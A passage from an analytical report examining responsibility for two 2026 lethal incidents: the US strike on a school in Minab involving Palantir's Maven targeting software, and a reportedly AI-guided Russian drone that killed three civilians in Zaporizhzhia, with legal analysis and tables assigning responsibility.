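If a basic check of a target takes an hour, ten people working 40 hours a week could check 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one person would need 25. The Los Angeles Times cautions that a check might not have raised enough doubt about Minab. But the school operated openly, and a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Someone whose job was to map the civilians around a target would have had a good chance of noticing the school.

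### What users expected of Maven

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has publicly explained why. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Palantir may be right about its contract, since two people familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. But listing a school as a recommended target is still a machine error as this report uses the term, whether the code or the data caused it. The company's defence is that Maven met its specification. The Patriot's designers could have said much the same about a battery built to run for only a few hours.

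The misunderstanding was dangerous because it could lead staff to think a check had been done when it hadn't. A targeting officer who believes that Maven has already compared a database entry with other intelligence may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry is correct, and see less reason to look at a recent image than an officer who knows that nobody has verified it. This is a form of automation bias, but paying closer attention wouldn't have prevented it, because the staff were waiting for a warning that Palantir says it never committed to providing.

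Central Command was in the best position to correct the mistake, because it trained the staff and could find out what the government had bought. Palantir also bears some responsibility if it knew what the staff believed. The same two people said that users of tools like Maven often understand them differently from what the contract says, and Palantir had employees at Central Command's headquarters keeping the software running. No published evidence shows that those employees knew what the staff expected in this case.

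A small change to Maven's display might have helped. If it had shown when someone last confirmed that each target was military, staff could have seen from an old date beside the Minab site that the entry needed checking.

### The war-crime finding and the US response

On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the US acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission thought the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence because the US was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

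The evidence is stronger for a breach of the duty to verify targets, because commercial images of the school had been available for years. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. Bill Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, says the attack also appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects, but adds in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that a war crime requires more than that.

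Criminal responsibility requires a person with a guilty state of mind. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that the targeting staff could hardly deny that they at least consciously accepted the risk. That goes a little too far. The school was obvious in recent images, but staff who didn't look at them, and who thought Maven would warn them, may not have been aware of the risk at all.

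The mission attributes recklessness to "the US", but the relevant knowledge can be spread across a government without any one official having all of it. The analyst knew that the site had changed but probably had no part in the strike. The people who approved the strike may have known only that the site was on the list. A prosecutor would do better to look at whoever decided to attack so many targets with so few people checking them. Lawfare similarly suggested that the inquiry consider whether Hegseth's cuts helped make the attack possible. The prosecutor would still have to prove that whoever made the decision was reckless, not just careless.

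No international court is likely to test the finding. Neither the US nor Iran belongs to the ICC, and the US could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. The Rome Statute also has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so an ICC prosecutor would have to bring a different charge.

The White House and State Department rejected the findings, according to the Associated Press. President Trump had first blamed Iran. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

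The Pentagon's own inquiry began in March and has been nearly complete for months. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related review had been delayed. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force the report's release, but the Pentagon had not published it by early December.

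The delay matters partly because Hegseth's advisers are helping to decide when the public sees an inquiry whose officials have linked his staff cuts to the strike. It also leaves a large gap in any attempt to assign responsibility:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee | Which rule reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database owner, reportedly the Defense Intelligence Agency | The site's entry, and whether analysts' notes reached it | That buildings change use, as this one visibly had | Workplace or military discipline. Criminal law only if someone was reckless |
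| Software maker, Palantir | What Maven checked and displayed | That users might expect more than the contract promised | Its contract. The combat immunity that defeated the Flight 655 families would probably block a lawsuit |
| Operators, Central Command's targeting staff | Whether to compare the entry with recent images | That an old entry could be wrong, unless they thought Maven had checked it | Military discipline, such as a charge of dereliction of duty. Criminal law if they were reckless |
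| Commanders and the defense secretary | The pace, the staffing and the final approval | That more targets and fewer checkers would mean more mistakes | Criminal law if they were reckless, and command responsibility if a subordinate committed a crime |
| State, the US | All of the above | Whatever its agencies knew between them | The duty to take feasible precautions, with reparation for a breach |

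The responsibility in the last row is the easiest to establish, because it doesn't require finding one person who knew enough. The families would still depend on Iran to press their claim.

### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers, forensic investigators and drone experts believe operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and left it to choose what to attack there, most likely propane tanks.

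Their case depends on the wreckage. According to *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, investigators found a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The computer was a Jetson Orin, a robotics module that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Its data were not encrypted. Officials say it contained pictures of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course, and code showing what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

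The missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need a radio link to an operator either. The computer doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, the Washington research centre, called it the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but many Russian and Ukrainian drones use AI only to follow a target that a pilot has selected. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* also notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile. Nvidia identified the module from photographs, which can't show what software it was running.

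The code is therefore the most important evidence, and the public knows about it only through Ukrainian officials and the experts who spoke to reporters. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. The account is plausible and fairly detailed, but nobody independent of the war has published an analysis of the code.

### Did the drone make a mistake?

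If the drone was meant to reach the propane tanks, it made a navigation error, because it failed to get round a building. There is no sign that it mistook one object for another. Ukrainian air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these test drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, so the drone's makers may have wanted it to attack tanks at a petrol station.

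The error may have reduced the number of deaths, because an explosion among propane tanks could have killed more people than one against a wall. A piloted drone might also have hit the wall. Its pilot might instead have seen people nearby and turned away, although a pilot under orders to hit a petrol station might have carried on.

No one outside Russia knows why its forces chose the petrol station. Fuel can be a lawful target if it supplies an army. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has tested autonomous weapons against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that Ukraine's former defence minister said these tests killed no civilians. A city petrol station is presumably civilian unless Russia had specific information that it was supplying troops. Even if Russia had such information, its commanders would still have to explain why they tested an experimental weapon there.

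| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee | Which rule reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the training images and maps, unknown | What the drone could recognise | That it would look for propane tanks wherever operators sent it | Criminal law, if they knowingly helped to attack civilian sites |
| Software maker, unknown | How the drone steered and chose an object | That it might hit a building or kill people near its target | The same. Nvidia made the computer, and export controls may reach whoever resold it to Russia |
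| Operators | The choice of petrol station and the launch | That people would be there | The war crimes of attacking civilians or civilian objects |
| Commander | The decision to test the drone over a city | That nobody could recall a drone with no radio link | The same crimes, and command responsibility for the crew's |
| State, Russia | The test programme | The danger of using an unproven weapon among civilians | Additional Protocol I, including weapons review and precautions, with reparation for a breach |

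If the Ukrainian account is right, responsibility is easier to assign at Zaporizhzhia than at Minab, even though a machine made the final choice there and people approved the target at Minab. The drone's operators knew they were sending it to a petrol station, and that matters more than whether they knew which tank it would attack. The people who approved the Minab strike may have believed they were attacking a military base.

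The ICC can also prosecute war crimes committed in Ukraine, including by Russians. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid, which shows it will treat strikes on civilian infrastructure as crimes. But someone would first have to identify the crew or their commander, and a drone that exchanges no radio signals with its operators leaves fewer clues about where they were. The families can file claims with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023 to record claims, though it doesn't pay them.

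### What better software would have prevented

| Failure | Would better software have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The database kept an outdated classification | Probably, if the software could reach the analyst's note or recent images |
| Staff thought Maven checked for stale data | Partly. A clearer display would have helped |
| Too few people checked too many targets | Partly. Software can speed up checks, but commanders may use the time to add targets |
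| Planners left out the civilian-harm team | No |
| The drone hit a wall | Probably, but it might then have reached the propane tanks |
| Operators sent a drone to a petrol station | No |

The outdated classification is the best example of a failure that software could have prevented, possibly without AI. If the analyst's system had automatically passed notes to the main database, the 2019 entry could have prompted someone to review the site.

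After the strike, Palantir added checks to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the checks had already caught some anomalies. This is an improvement, and it suggests that what the staff had been expecting was technically possible. But nobody has published how many errors the checks miss, or whether they can search systems like the one that held the analyst's note.

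Suppose two of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian, and the software flags 90 per cent of such targets and 5 per cent of the rest. It would raise about 52 flags, which people could review in about 17 hours at 20 minutes each, far less time than checking every target would take. But only about one flag in 29 would be correct, so staff in a hurry might start dismissing them. Staff might also stop checking the other 948 targets and so overlook a civilian one that the software had missed. The new checks make it more reasonable for staff to rely on Maven, so Palantir and the Pentagon now need to agree on what it does and doesn't verify, and make those terms visible to users.

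Some experts go further and argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary bomb or shell can't detect what it is about to hit. Minab supports their argument, since a missile that recognised a playground and turned away might have saved the children even after every earlier check had failed. At Zaporizhzhia, by the Ukrainian account, engineers had trained the drone to recognise propane tanks. They could perhaps have trained it to turn away from people too, but if its operators wanted to hit a petrol station with people in it, better recognition would only have made the drone more dangerous.
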